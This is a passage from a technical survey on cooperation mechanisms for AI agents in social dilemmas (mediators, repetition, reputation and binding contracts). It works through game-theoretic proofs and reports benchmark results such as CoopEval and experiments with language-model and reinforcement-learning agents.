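Finding that plan is harder in a long game. When Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator only to maximise welfare, agents sometimes refused to delegate, either because the plan didn't suit them or because they could exploit agents that did. Adding constraints that kept delegation worthwhile solved this. The mediator could also achieve more when each decision to delegate lasted for several steps.

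A mediator has to know which agents have delegated, but it doesn't have to see what the other agents do. The gateway in the example can work without detecting flooding, as long as it controls the agents that delegate. An agent that delegates but keeps a second login could flood the database while the gateway holds both agents' official queries to the moderate rate. The agents must also trust the gateway to follow its plan. Because the gateway moves no money between them, it can't help in a case like the job worth 10, where one agent loses by cooperating.

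### Repetition and reputation

Agents that meet repeatedly can enforce cooperation without a third party. Under a strategy called grim trigger, an agent cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. Suppose each round of the database game is followed by another with probability δ. By defecting, an agent gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, when it gets −2 instead of −1. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so defecting brings no net gain if δ is at least 1/2. At δ = 0.8, the agent would gain 1 and lose an expected 4. The threat of punishment is credible because defecting is the best reply to a partner that will defect.

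The agents must not know which round will be the last. If they did, they would defect in that round, since nothing comes after it. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each agent also has to recognise its partner and see accurately what the partner did. Under grim trigger, a single false report of flooding ends cooperation permanently.

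If partners change every round, an agent may never again meet the one that cheated it, so other agents have to punish the cheat. They need a record of past behaviour, but a list of actions alone can mislead them, because an agent that defected against a known cheat looks just like a cheat. A rule called standing avoids this by labelling every agent good at the start and bad only if it defects against a good partner. Agents then cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones.

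To apply the rule, an agent has to know whom its partner defected against and whether that other agent was good, which depends on the other agent's earlier partners. Reputation therefore requires a long, reliable record that everyone can read. It also requires lasting identities, since an agent that returns under a new name starts out good again.

### How the tools compared in CoopEval

Tewolde and colleagues' CoopEval benchmark compares these tools, apart from payments for honest reports, on the same language models. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They played in every combination and made more than 50,000 decisions in four social dilemmas:

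- Prisoner's dilemma: the payoffs are those of the database game with 3 added to each.
- Public goods game: each of three agents either keeps one unit or puts it into a pool. The pool grows by half, and all three share it equally.
- Traveller's dilemma: two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller gets that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2 and the other gets the lower price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other.
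- Trust game: one agent decides whether to invest more money with another, which decides whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does.

In the repeated games, there was an 80% chance of another round, and the models saw what had happened in the last three rounds. Reputation was tested with a short record, which contained only the agents' own past games, and a long record, which added the histories of their earlier partners. For contracts and mediators, each model proposed a design, and the models then voted for every design they approved of. Any agent could delegate to the winning mediator, but the winning contract took effect only if all the agents signed it.

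The table shows how much of the possible gain each tool achieved, with universal defection as 0% and universal cooperation as 100%. The figures for each game are based on the models' average payoffs. The last column comes from the simulation in which users move towards the models that earn more.

| Tool | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After better models spread |
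|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, long record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | not calculated |
| Reputation, short record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | not calculated |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | nearly 100% |

Repetition beat both versions of reputation in every game. The order of the top three is less settled, because they were close together in the prisoner's dilemma and repetition came first in the trust game. Much of the lead contracts have over mediation comes from the public goods game.

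Some agents did poorly even when the average across agents was high. Under contracts, the Gemini model without reasoning earned 114% of the cooperative payoff gain, while Claude earned 56%. In the public goods game, Claude's average payoff was 0.85, less than the 1 it would have earned if everyone had defected, though its payoff varied widely between runs.

### Why tools that are equal in theory did unequally well

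Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediation, contracts, repetition and reputation with a full record can each sustain, in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, any outcome that is better for every agent than an equilibrium of the original game. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of further rounds. The theorem shows that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but the agents still have to find it. The results suggest that the tools differ in how much each agent must work out for itself and how much it must guess about the others.

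Contracts require the least guessing about what other agents will do. One good proposal is enough, and once everyone has signed it, cooperation can be the best action whatever the others do. In the public goods game, 94% of proposals had this property. In the trust game, proposals from every model except Claude had it only half to two-thirds of the time, which fits the weaker result for contracts in that game.

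Good mediators were also common, but GPT-4o and Qwen3 30B didn't use them consistently. In some cases GPT-4o identified delegating as the dominant strategy but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Mediation does about as well as contracts once such models have dropped out of the population.

Repetition doesn't give agents a plan, so each has to choose a strategy without knowing whether the others will choose a compatible one. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3 30B often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, which is a poor start when cooperation depends on reciprocity.

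Under reputation, agents also face strangers, and the models mentioned uncertainty about other agents' intentions in 58% of their explanations. They cooperated less with agents that had just cooperated than with agents that had no history, so good behaviour earned little reward. Cooperation fell when the models saw the long record that the theory calls for, perhaps because they handle long, nested histories badly. In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation under reputation tended to be higher when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

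The simulation removes many of these mistakes by shrinking the share of models that make them. Without a mechanism, the same process pushes out the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, and the gain falls from 7% to 2%. With repetition, mediation or contracts, models that cooperate well earn more, so selection favours them. However, the simulation only changes the proportions of six existing models and doesn't include a new model that a deployer has trained to exploit the others.

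### Why universal defection remains an equilibrium

None of these tools rules out universal defection. In the mediated database game, an agent that expects the other to defect gets −2 whether it delegates or defects, so it has no reason to delegate. A contract needs every signature, so an agent that expects the other to refuse gains nothing by signing. In a repeated game, an agent loses 1 each time it cooperates with a partner that always defects. The same is true under reputation if everyone always defects.

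Like the revelation principle, the theorem shows only that at least one equilibrium gives the outcome the designer wants, which Novikov calls partial implementation. A cautious designer would instead judge a mechanism by its worst equilibrium. Novikov notes that in incentive problems, arbitrarily small bonuses can be enough to meet this stricter standard.

A bonus works in the mediated database game because an agent that expects the other to defect is indifferent between delegating and defecting. If the gateway's owner pays 0.1 to every agent that delegates, delegating is strictly better than defecting whatever the other agent does, and universal defection is no longer an equilibrium. The owner pays 0.2 in total when both delegate. A small bonus for signing has the same effect on a contract that makes cooperation dominant once it is in force. In the repeated game, a bonus of 0.1 is too small,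 because an agent that cooperates with a partner that always defects loses 1 in each round.

### Matching the tool to the conditions

CoopEval tests the tools under ideal conditions. Agents see every payoff and an accurate record of past actions in their prompts. Signed contracts always pay out, and mediators always follow their plans. Each game has two to four actions, so a contract can set a payment for each.

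The tools depend on these conditions to different degrees, so their ranking could change in deployment. If flooding leaves a trace only half the time, the contract's payment has to rise above 2 to deter it. The gateway's plan works unchanged because it doesn't rely on detecting flooding. But if the deployers refuse to give up control of their agents' access to the database, the gateway is useless and a contract may be the best remaining option.

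Sometimes the designer can avoid the choice by removing the harmful action, for example by capping every agent's query rate. This requires direct control over the tools or resources the agents use, and it can also block legitimate uses. In an example from Madmon and Tennenholtz, banning a pricing tool from a negotiation raises welfare from 7.80 to 8.47 but lowers the payoff of the deployer that loses the tool from 3.90 to 3.85.

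If the harmful action has to stay available, or the problem is hidden information, the choice depends on which of the following requirements the designer can meet.

| Problem | Tool | What someone must observe | What must be committed to and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents may lie about what a resource is worth to them | Second-price auction or VCG rule | Only the reports | The organiser applies the announced rule and collects the payments |
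| Agents want to match but may choose differently | Trusted recommendation | Nothing, but the agents must receive matching advice | Nothing, since each agent gains by following it if the others do |
| Defecting pays, or one agent needs compensation for cooperating | Contract | Each agent's action, or a result that reveals it | All agents accept in advance, and someone can make them pay |
| Defecting pays, and agents are willing to hand over control | Mediator | Who has delegated | The mediator follows a known plan, and delegating agents can't also act for themselves |
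| Defecting pays, and the same agents keep meeting | Repetition | The partner's past actions | No outside enforcement, but further rounds must be likely and the last one unknown |
| Defecting pays, and partners keep changing | Reputation | Past actions and whom they were aimed at | Agents keep their identities, and someone maintains an accurate shared record |

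## What binding contracts guarantee, and on what conditions

The theorem behind CoopEval allows bad equilibria alongside the cooperative one. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* proves a stronger result for one way of agreeing on contracts. If the contracts can refer to enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises welfare, so welfare doesn't depend on which of these equilibria the agents reach.

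### The game and the contract

The theorem covers Markov games. At each step, the game is in some state *s*, and each of the *n* agents chooses an action. The state and their joint action *a* determine agent *i*'s reward *Rᵢ*(*s*, *a*) and the probability *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) that the next state is *s′*. A reward *k* steps later counts γᵏ times as much as one now, where γ is a discount factor below 1. In a longer version of the database game, the state could be the length of the queue, and flooding would slow the other agent for as long as the queue lasted. Haupt and colleagues state the theorem for fully observable games, in which every agent sees the state.

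A contract θ specifies a transfer θᵢ(*s*, *a*) to each agent for every state and joint action. The transfers always sum to zero, and a negative one means that the agent pays. While the contract is in force, agent *i* receives *Rᵢ* + θᵢ instead of *Rᵢ*. The agents go through three stages:

1. One designated agent proposes a contract.
2. The other agents accept or refuse it.
3. The agents play the game. The contract is in force if everyone accepted it, and otherwise there are no transfers.

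An agent under such a contract can still take any action, but some actions cost it money. Researchers have also studied contracts that bind agents to particular actions without payments. Agents accept these contracts only if the agreed actions leave each of them better off, which rules out any plan in which one agent loses so that another can gain more.

### The proof

Let *W*\* be the highest welfare the agents can achieve in the game, and let *dⱼ* be what agent *j* gets when no contract is in force. In the model, an agent's strategy depends only on the current state, so *dⱼ* is the same whichever offer the agents refused. If strategies could also depend on past offers, the agents could punish the proposer for a particular offer by playing differently after refusing it.

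The first step limits what the proposer can gain. Every other agent can refuse, so none accepts less than *dⱼ*. Transfers only move payoffs between agents, so the total can't exceed *W*\*. The proposer therefore gets at most *W*\* minus the sum of the others' *dⱼ*. In the one-step database game, *W*\* is −2 and B gets −2 without a contract, so if A proposes, A gets at most −2 − (−2) = 0.

The second step is to find a contract that comes as close to this limit as the proposer likes. Economists call this a forcing contract. It names a plan that maximises welfare and fines any agent that departs from it, splitting the money equally among the other agents. It also includes a fixed fee that leaves each agent other than the proposer with *dⱼ* plus a small amount ε. If A sets the fine at 2 and charges B a fee of 0.99, so that ε is 0.01, the payoffs are as follows.

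| A's forcing contract | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −0.01, −1.99 | −0.01, −2.99 |
| **A defects** | −1.01, −1.99 | −1.01, −2.99 |

A gets −0.01 and B gets −1.99 by cooperating, whatever the other does. The same approach works in longer games if each agent's share of a fine covers the most it could lose over the rest of the game when another agent departs from the plan. An agent that follows the plan then always gets at least its planned payoff. Since the planned payoffs add up to *W*\*, every equilibrium under the contract gives each agent exactly its planned payoff and produces welfare of *W*\*.

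B accepts because −1.99 is better than −2. The same argument holds for any smaller positive ε, so A gets its limit of 0 in every equilibrium. A can reach that limit only if welfare is maximised. The same is true of the proposer in any game the theorem covers, so every equilibrium maximises welfare.

In equilibrium, ε is zero, and B accepts even though it gains nothing. If B refused whenever it was indifferent, A would have no best offer, because it could always do better by making ε smaller.

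### Can everyone refuse?

Suppose there is an equilibrium in which B refuses A's offer and both defect. A gets −2, but it could have got −0.01 by offering the contract above, so this is not an equilibrium. The appendix to *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* rules out refusal in this way, with the proposer adding ε to each agent's payoff so that accepting is strictly better than having no contract.

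With two agents the argument is complete, since A is bound by its own offer and only B has yet to answer. With three or more agents that vote at the same time, it needs an extra assumption. If B expects C to refuse, B's vote changes nothing, and B won't receive the promised ε because the contract won't take effect. B may therefore refuse, and C may refuse for the same reason. The argument works if each agent votes as though its vote will decide the outcome, or if the agents vote in turn and see the earlier votes. A small bonus for signing, paid even if the contract fails, would also work.

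In CoopEval, it can be an equilibrium for every agent to refuse to sign, even with only two agents, because one agent's signature has no effect without the other's. Tewolde and colleagues point out that Haupt and colleagues' variant can exclude such inefficient equilibria but splits the gains unequally.

Letting agents make commitments that no one else has to accept can also fail. Tewolde and colleagues cite 2005 work by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie on agents that make binding promises to pay without anyone else's consent. Such promises don't always produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. For example, suppose a lone defector in the database game got 0.5 instead of 0. A could promise B 1.01 for cooperating and then defect. B would cooperate, since it would get −1.99 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. A would end with −0.51, which is better than the −1 it gets from mutual cooperation,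 but welfare would be −2.5 instead of −2.

### Why the proposer takes the whole gain

Cooperation raises welfare in the database game from −4 to −2. Under the equilibrium contract, A gets 0 and B gets −2, the same as B would get without a contract. The whole gain of 2 goes to A because A makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and B's only alternative is mutual defection.

An equilibrium can fail to maximise welfare when several agents propose contracts, even though this seems the natural way to share the gain more fairly. The appendix gives an example with two proposers. An agent can use its own contract to steer the game towards states where it would do well by refusing the other's offer. The other agent then has to offer it more, but getting to those states can waste welfare.

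A coin toss before the game could decide which agent proposes. Only one agent would then make an offer, so the theorem would still hold, and each agent in the database game would get −1 on average. But one of them would end up with −2, which may not satisfy a deployer whose agents play only once.

The researchers suggest restricting the transfers that contracts can include, though this may reduce welfare. It does not reduce welfare in the database game. If contracts may include fines but no fees, A's best offer is a fine that makes both agents cooperate, and each gets −1. The restriction does reduce welfare when one agent has to lose for the group to gain. In the example of the job worth 10 to B, A would not do the job if the contract could not include payment for it.

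### Contracts that depend only on states

The forcing contract above refers to actions directly, so someone has to observe every action of every agent. It can also become very large. With eight agents and five actions each, a fully general contract sets transfers for 5⁸ = 390,625 joint actions in every state.

The theorem also holds for contracts that refer only to states, provided that deviations are detectable. Let *a*\* be the joint action that the plan calls for in state *s*. The condition concerns the following sets of possible next states:

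- *C*(*s*) contains every state that has a positive probability of coming next if all agents follow *a*\*.
- *Dᵢ*(*s*) contains every state that has a positive probability of coming next if agent *i* takes some other action while the rest follow *a*\*.

Deviations are detectable if the sets *C*(*s*), *D*₁(*s*), …, *Dₙ*(*s*) do not overlap in any state *s*. The next state then shows whether an agent departed from the plan and, if so, which one. The contract can impose the earlier fine one step later, multiplied by 1/γ to make up for the delay. At γ = 0.99, a fine of 2 becomes about 2.02.

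The condition holds if the state of the database game includes a log that identifies any agent that flooded the database. If the log shows an overload but not its source, *D*₁ and *D*₂ overlap. If honest use can also overload the database, however rarely, *C* overlaps with both. The condition depends only on which states are possible, so evidence that is right 99% of the time does not satisfy it.

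A contract that refers only to states needs one set of transfers per state, instead of one for every combination of state and joint action. How much this saves depends on how the state records deviations. With eight agents, a log that names either the offender or nobody has only nine possible entries. A designer could always make deviations detectable by copying the agents' last joint action into the state, but that would multiply the number of states by 390,625, the number of possible joint actions, and so save nothing.

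A state must also mean the same thing however the agents reached it. If a long queue can result from either compliance during a busy hour or flooding during a quiet one, its length alone doesn't show whether the agents complied, so the state must also record the hour.

### What the proof asks of enforcement

The proof relies heavily on the assumption that agents cannot break a contract, which allows fines of any size. A single departure from the agreed behavior can change every later state, so the fine must exceed everything the agent could gain over the rest of the game. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, that gain can be as high as 100. An agent whose deployer can pay only 10 might still gain by departing.

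To write the forcing contract, the proposer also has to work out the welfare-maximising plan and what every other agent would get without a contract. Suppose B could get −1.5 by itself because it has a partial copy of the data, but A doesn't know this. A's offer of −1.99 is then too low, and B refuses it even though a contract could have made both agents better off.

### Five games and a training method

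The researchers tested contracts on reinforcement learning agents in groups of two, four and eight. They used contracts set by a single number, θ, rather than forcing contracts. For each game, the researchers decided in advance what θ would control, and the proposer then chose its value from a fixed range.

| Game | Source of the dilemma | What θ sets |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each agent gains by defecting | A fine for defecting, from 0 to the number of agents |
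| Public Goods | Each agent gains by contributing less to a common pool | A charge on whatever an agent holds back, from 0 to 1.2 per unit |
| Harvest | Apples regrow faster near other apples, but each agent gains by eating those that are left | A fine for eating an apple with fewer than four others within a radius of 5, from 0 to 10 |
| Cleanup | Apples grow only if someone spends time clearing waste | A payment for each piece of waste cleared, from 0 to 0.2 |
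| Emergency Merge | Cars gain by reaching a merge quickly, which delays the ambulance behind them | A payment to each car per unit of distance behind the ambulance when it merges, from 0 to 100 |

In the first three games, the other agents share the money equally. In Cleanup, they jointly pay the agent that clears the waste.

In Emergency Merge, each step of delay lowers the ambulance's reward by 100 and a car's by only 1, so welfare is highest when the cars let the ambulance through. But a car that gives way only loses time, so it would refuse a contract that required this without paying it. With a payment of θ = 10 per unit of distance, a car that merges 3 units behind the ambulance receives 30, while a car that merges 2 units ahead pays 20.

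The researchers compared contracting with three other methods. In separate training, each agent learned to maximise its own reward. In joint training, a single controller chose everyone's actions to maximise total reward. In gifting, agents could give each other some of their reward during play but couldn't commit to doing so in advance. The researchers cite a proof that gifting leaves the Nash equilibria of the original game unchanged.

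The first approach, vanilla contracting, trained agents on the contracting game with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It worked in the simple games but performed poorly in Harvest and Cleanup, particularly with more agents. Early in training, agents haven't learned how to respond to a contract, so even a good one produces bad results. The proposer may then stop offering it before the others have learned to play well under it.

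Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA) trains agents to play under contracts before it trains them to choose contracts. For the first 90% of training episodes, the algorithm draws contracts at random, and the agents learn to play under each of them. It then freezes how they play and uses the last 10% to train them to propose and accept contracts. By then, the agents' rewards reflect each contract's value more accurately. The researchers describe the 90/10 split as arbitrary.

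Requiring unanimous acceptance also makes learning harder. If seven agents each accept at random half the time, a proposal passes only once in 128 attempts on average, so the proposer rarely learns what it would have achieved. During the second phase, MOCA therefore picks a few of the other agents at random and counts only their votes. In the experiments, two voters worked well in all five games. With two voters, the chance of acceptance in this example rises to one in four. Counting fewer votes also makes each one more likely to decide the outcome, so training partly avoids the voting problem that arises with three or more agents.

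### What the agents learned

Each method had five runs, with a million plays of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods and five million time steps of the other games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contracting reached the best possible welfare with two, four and eight agents, while gifting and separate training ended near the poor equilibrium of the original game.

In Harvest and Cleanup, MOCA almost always matched joint training and often far exceeded it, including in cases where vanilla contracting failed. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where separate training did best. The researchers explain that two agents on such a wide grid hardly get in each other's way, so a contract has little conflict to resolve. In Emergency Merge, MOCA, vanilla contracting and joint training achieved similar welfare, and both forms of contracting did much better than separate training.

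MOCA did worse in Public Goods. With more agents, joint training outperformed it, but vanilla contracting kept up with joint training. The best behaviour in this game is to contribute everything, and agents probably discover this early under some of the better contracts. Concentrating on those contracts from the start therefore helps, whereas MOCA keeps spending time on bad ones.

No contract can raise welfare above *W*\*, so wherever contracting beat joint training, the single controller had failed to find the best plan. The researchers attribute this failure to the number of joint actions, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. The experiments show that contracts helped these agents a great deal, but in the harder games, matching or beating joint training doesn't show how close the agents came to the theorem's guarantee.

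The researchers' later code release, Algorithmic Alignment Lab's *Formal Contracts for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, includes a solver as an alternative to learned proposals. The solver uses the agents' estimates of their own payoffs to find the contract with the highest welfare among those that all of them would accept. This avoids training a proposer, but the solver needs access to every agent's estimates, which rival deployers might not want to share. Christoffersen's *Mitigating Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Formal Contracting* leaves groups of more than eight agents to future work.

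These experiments date from 2022 and 2023, and their agents were small neural networks that learned each game from scratch. The language models in CoopEval could read the rules of an unfamiliar game and write their own contracts, but that doesn't guarantee that they reason as the theorem assumes. When Tewolde and colleagues added a stag hunt, where joint cooperation is already an equilibrium, contracts were the only mechanism that didn't get GPT-4o and Qwen3 30B to cooperate reliably. The researchers suggest that contracts may be too complicated for less capable models.

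The contracts for Harvest and Cleanup also depended on people who understood those games. Someone had to realise that eating an isolated apple does more harm than eating one in a cluster, and then set the threshold at four neighbours within a radius of 5. In more realistic settings, it may be much harder to identify what causes the harm. The researchers propose that agents learn which features of a state a contract should refer to. Haupt and colleagues show that richer sets of contracts lead to higher welfare even when agents see only part of the state.

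## Deciding what a contract can refer to

The Harvest contract sets the same fine for eating an apple whether it has three other apples nearby or none, although apples grow back more slowly when they have fewer neighbours. Every contract makes simplifications like this, and some but not all of them lower welfare.

### Situations that share a rule

A contract language divides the situations the agents could face into a partition, a set of groups with each situation in exactly one group. A contract can refer to a group but not to a particular situation within it, so one rule has to cover the whole group. A language with finer groups is more expressive. Actions can share a rule too. For example, a contract that counts queries applies the same rule to heavy and light queries.

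Suppose the database has busy hours, when the payoffs are those of the original game, and quiet hours, when flooding slows nobody down. Both agents know which kind of hour it is. In a quiet hour, an agent gets 0 by flooding and −1 by querying at the moderate rate, whatever the other does. Welfare is highest if both agents query at the moderate rate in busy hours and flood in quiet ones. If half the hours are busy, welfare depends on the contract as follows.

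| Contract | Busy hour | Quiet hour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| Fine of 1.5 in every hour | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Fine of 1.5 in busy hours only | −2 | 0 | −1 |

A contract that can't refer to the kind of hour has to use one of the first two rules, and either one loses an average of 1 per hour when half the hours are busy. More generally, if a share *q* of the hours is busy, having no fine loses an average of 2*q* per hour, and a fine in every hour loses 2(1 − *q*). If one hour in ten is busy, the designer can drop the fine and lose only 0.2 per hour.

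*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) calls a group of situations incontractible if no single combination of actions is best in all of them. Busy and quiet hours form such a group, but weekdays and weekends don't if the agents should behave the same way on both.

A single rule is sometimes enough even in an incontractible group. Suppose speed matters more in quiet hours, so that an agent querying at the moderate rate gets −2 instead of −1. Flooding then gains an agent 2 in a quiet hour and 1 in a busy one. The agents know which kind of hour it is, so a fine of 1.5 in every hour stops flooding only in busy hours, which is the best outcome. If flooding gained an agent more in busy hours than in quiet ones, any fine large enough to stop it in busy hours would also stop it in quiet hours.

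### Richer contracts are harder to learn

Haupt and colleagues show that richer sets of contracts raise welfare, even when agents see only part of the state. This extends the main contracting theorem to more realistic cases, since few designers can offer agents a full view of the state or a contract that refers to everything relevant. The reason is easiest to see when one agent proposes the contract and can charge the others a fee, because that agent gains most when welfare is highest. A richer set still contains all the old contracts, so the proposer can use one of those if the new ones are no better.

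When contracts can refer to more conditions, agents have more contracts to learn about. In the researchers' Prisoner's Dilemma, MOCA ran 900,000 plays with randomly drawn contracts. If a contract had a single fine with ten possible levels, each of the ten contracts would get about 90,000 plays. Separate fines for busy and quiet hours would make 100 contracts with about 9,000 plays each, and a third fine would make 1,000 contracts with about 900 each. A neural network can apply some of what it learns under one contract to similar ones, so the number of plays needed should grow more slowly than the number of contracts.

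Haupt and colleagues describe designing a contract set as a trade-off between exploration (trying contracts out) and exploitation (using the best one found). Agents can explore a small set thoroughly, but it may contain no good contracts.

### Why contracts stay incomplete

A contract is incomplete if it treats alike situations that call for different actions. Huang and colleagues collect several reasons that economists have given for this:

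- **No proof:** Both parties may see something that neither can prove to a court. Oliver Hart and John Moore studied who then gets to decide what the contract leaves open. In their theory, this power comes from owning the asset, so the database's owner might decide what counts as unreasonable load.
- **No finite description:** Luca Anderlini and Leonardo Felli argued in 1994 that some situations are too complex to describe in any finite language.
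- **The cost of writing:** If one hour in a thousand is busy, a clause that singles out busy hours saves 0.002 per hour and may not be worth drafting.
- **The cost of enforcement:** The parties may be able to write a clause that nobody can afford to apply.
- **Deliberate vagueness:** The parties may leave a term open to keep some freedom of action.

Szentes (2013), in *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems*, studies principals (the parties that offer contracts) who can make their contracts depend on one another's. Every contract must be expressible in a precise formal language, but the contracts principals offer in equilibrium are still, in general, incomplete.

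### Foreseeing payoffs instead of events

In 1999 Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that indescribable events need not matter. Suppose the two agents can't say in advance what will make an hour quiet. They know that flooding will lower the other agent's payoff by 2 in some hours and not at all in the rest, and they know how likely each case is. Their contract can refer to these payoffs instead of the events that cause them. At the start of each hour, both agents report which payoffs apply, and the fine for flooding is in force unless both report that flooding is harmless.

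The contract could encourage honesty by making each agent pay 3 to an outsider whenever their reports differ. An agent that expects the other to be honest then does best by being honest too. Both agents telling the same lie is also an equilibrium, though a longer sequence of reports and challenges can rule it out.

This only works if the agents can't renegotiate. When their reports differ, both are about to lose 3, so both would gain by cancelling the penalty. If they expect to cancel it, the penalty no longer deters lying. Hart, Moore and Ilya Segal questioned the assumption that parties can commit not to renegotiate, pointing to bounded rationality and the complexity of the events. AI agents may find this commitment easier than people do, because a program can hold the payments and release them under fixed rules. Foreseeing their payoffs could be harder for them than committing, because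 Ford and colleagues found language models' preference judgments to be inconsistent.

### What the impossibility theorem assumes

Huang and colleagues argue that in a social dilemma with incontractible groups, no mechanism can achieve the highest welfare with selfish agents. They measure the shortfall under a mechanism *M* by its cooperation gap,

Δ(*M*) = E[*W*\*(ω) − *W*ᴹ(ω)],

where ω is the situation, *W*\*(ω) is the highest possible welfare in that situation, and *W*ᴹ(ω) is the welfare of the best equilibrium among selfish agents under *M*. E stands for the average over situations, weighted by their probability. The theorem states that Δ(*M*) is greater than zero for every mechanism that the contract language allows.

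The theorem assumes strict incontractibility, which means that under every allowed mechanism there are situations, with positive probability, in which no welfare-maximising combination of actions is an equilibrium. This assumption nearly implies the conclusion, because in those situations the best equilibrium must be worse than the best outcome, so the average gap between them is positive. The proof also shows that the gap is at least the probability of the least likely situation times the smallest welfare loss from missing the best outcome. In the first example with busy and quiet hours, this minimum is 1/2 × 1 = 0.5, and the actual loss is 1.

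The theorem therefore doesn't show that grouping unlike situations causes a loss, and the fine that worked as a price is a counterexample to that broader claim. Huang and colleagues' main definition excludes such cases because it requires a mechanism to produce the same game in every situation in a group, while their appendix requires only that the mechanism's payments be the same.

Two results in the appendix are more informative because they give conditions under which the assumption holds. Both apply to dilemmas in which defecting is always better for the agent. If the evidence is the same whether or not an agent defects, as with the unnoticed flooder, its payment is also the same, so it defects. If an agent gains more from defecting than the largest possible penalty takes away, as with the agent that has only 0.8 in its account, it defects even when everyone can prove it.

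Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails if contracts can refer to everything relevant, or if unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome. They consider full contractibility unrealistic. That is reasonable, but how much a particular contract loses then has to be measured.

### Hidden effort in two-player games

To measure the loss, Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and Grok 4.1 Fast on prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts from GT-HarmBench. They gave each player a second choice, between high and low effort, that the other player can't see. In one scenario, two companies that rent out AI models each decide whether to enforce safeguards, and whether to do it with careful monitoring and human review or mostly by ticking boxes.

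Two copies of a model could first negotiate a contract over up to five turns. The contract could refer to the visible choice but not to effort. In one condition the contract was prose that nobody enforced. In another, a separate model turned the agreement into a program that could fine players, transfer points between them or override their visible choices. Some agents had instructions to maximise their own payoff, others had instructions to maximise the group's total, and the rest had neither goal.

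The table shows how often both players cooperated with high effort, which was the best possible outcome. The figures are averages over the five models.

| Goal in the instructions | Game | No contract | Unenforced prose | Enforced code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 10% | 39% |
| Own payoff | Stag hunt | 15% | 17% | 32% |
| Neither | Prisoner's dilemma | 9% | 89% | 87% |
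| Neither | Stag hunt | 28% | 94% | 82% |
| Group total | Prisoner's dilemma | over 99% | 100% | over 99% |
| Group total | Stag hunt | 100% | over 99% | 98% |

Under code contracts that were enforced, selfish agents cooperated in 82% of prisoner's dilemmas and 98% of stag hunts, but often with low effort. In games without a hidden choice of effort, group-minded agents under code contracts reached the best outcome only 16 percentage points more often than selfish ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When effort was hidden, the difference was about 60 points in the prisoner's dilemma and 68 in the stag hunt.

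These percentages overstate the loss of welfare, because they count a near miss as a complete failure. For example, before the researchers add effort to a game, each player might get 12 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. Their method then gives a cooperating pair the following payoffs.

| | B makes high effort | B makes low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes high effort** | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
| **A makes low effort** | 12, 7 | 6, 6 |

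Once a contract has ruled out defection, this is a game of chicken, where each player's best reply is to choose the opposite effort level from the other. In the two equilibria without randomising, one player works hard and the other doesn't, so welfare is 19 instead of 20. The cooperation gap in the theorem is based on the best equilibrium, so it is only 1 here.

The agents may do worse than that because nothing determines which of them should work hard. If both choose at random in equilibrium, each works hard one third of the time, so both work hard in only one game in nine, and welfare averages 16. In the experiment's prisoner's dilemma, selfish agents under code contracts earned 63% of what group-minded agents earned without a contract. In the stag hunt, they earned 87%.

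The contracts might have worked better if they could have referred to results. In the safeguards scenario, everyone can see abuse reports and high-profile incidents, but the program had access only to the visible choices. A bonus like the miner's could reward results that effort makes more likely, and an audit could check effort directly.

### A contract the agents could have written

In Huang and colleagues' other experiment, the contract language was not the obstacle. Five agents fish for up to 12 months in a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to that limit, but the population collapses if it falls below 5 tons. When the lake is full, the agents can take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, and the remaining 50 tons will grow back to 100. Each month they can adopt a new contract if three of the five agree.

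A contract could easily set a cap of 10 tons each, yet code contracts lowered the total catch by about 28 tons on average compared with no contract. Unenforced prose contracts raised it by about 32 tons. Among selfish agents, the lake lasted longer under code contracts than without a contract (8.3 months versus 6.2). But efficiency, which compares the catch with what the lake could sustain, was lower under code contracts (0.65 versus 0.84).

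Many of the caps were too low. With a cap of 3 tons per agent, the agents take 15 tons from a full lake and leave 85. Those 85 tons can grow only to 100, so the agents give up 35 tons a month without gaining anything later. One group of GPT-4o agents set a cap of 1.5 tons per agent until the stock recovered to 75 tons.

The agents also renegotiated in only 12.2% of rounds in which the code contract in force was provably inefficient. By contrast, the worry in the debate over Maskin and Tirole's argument was that parties would renegotiate too readily.

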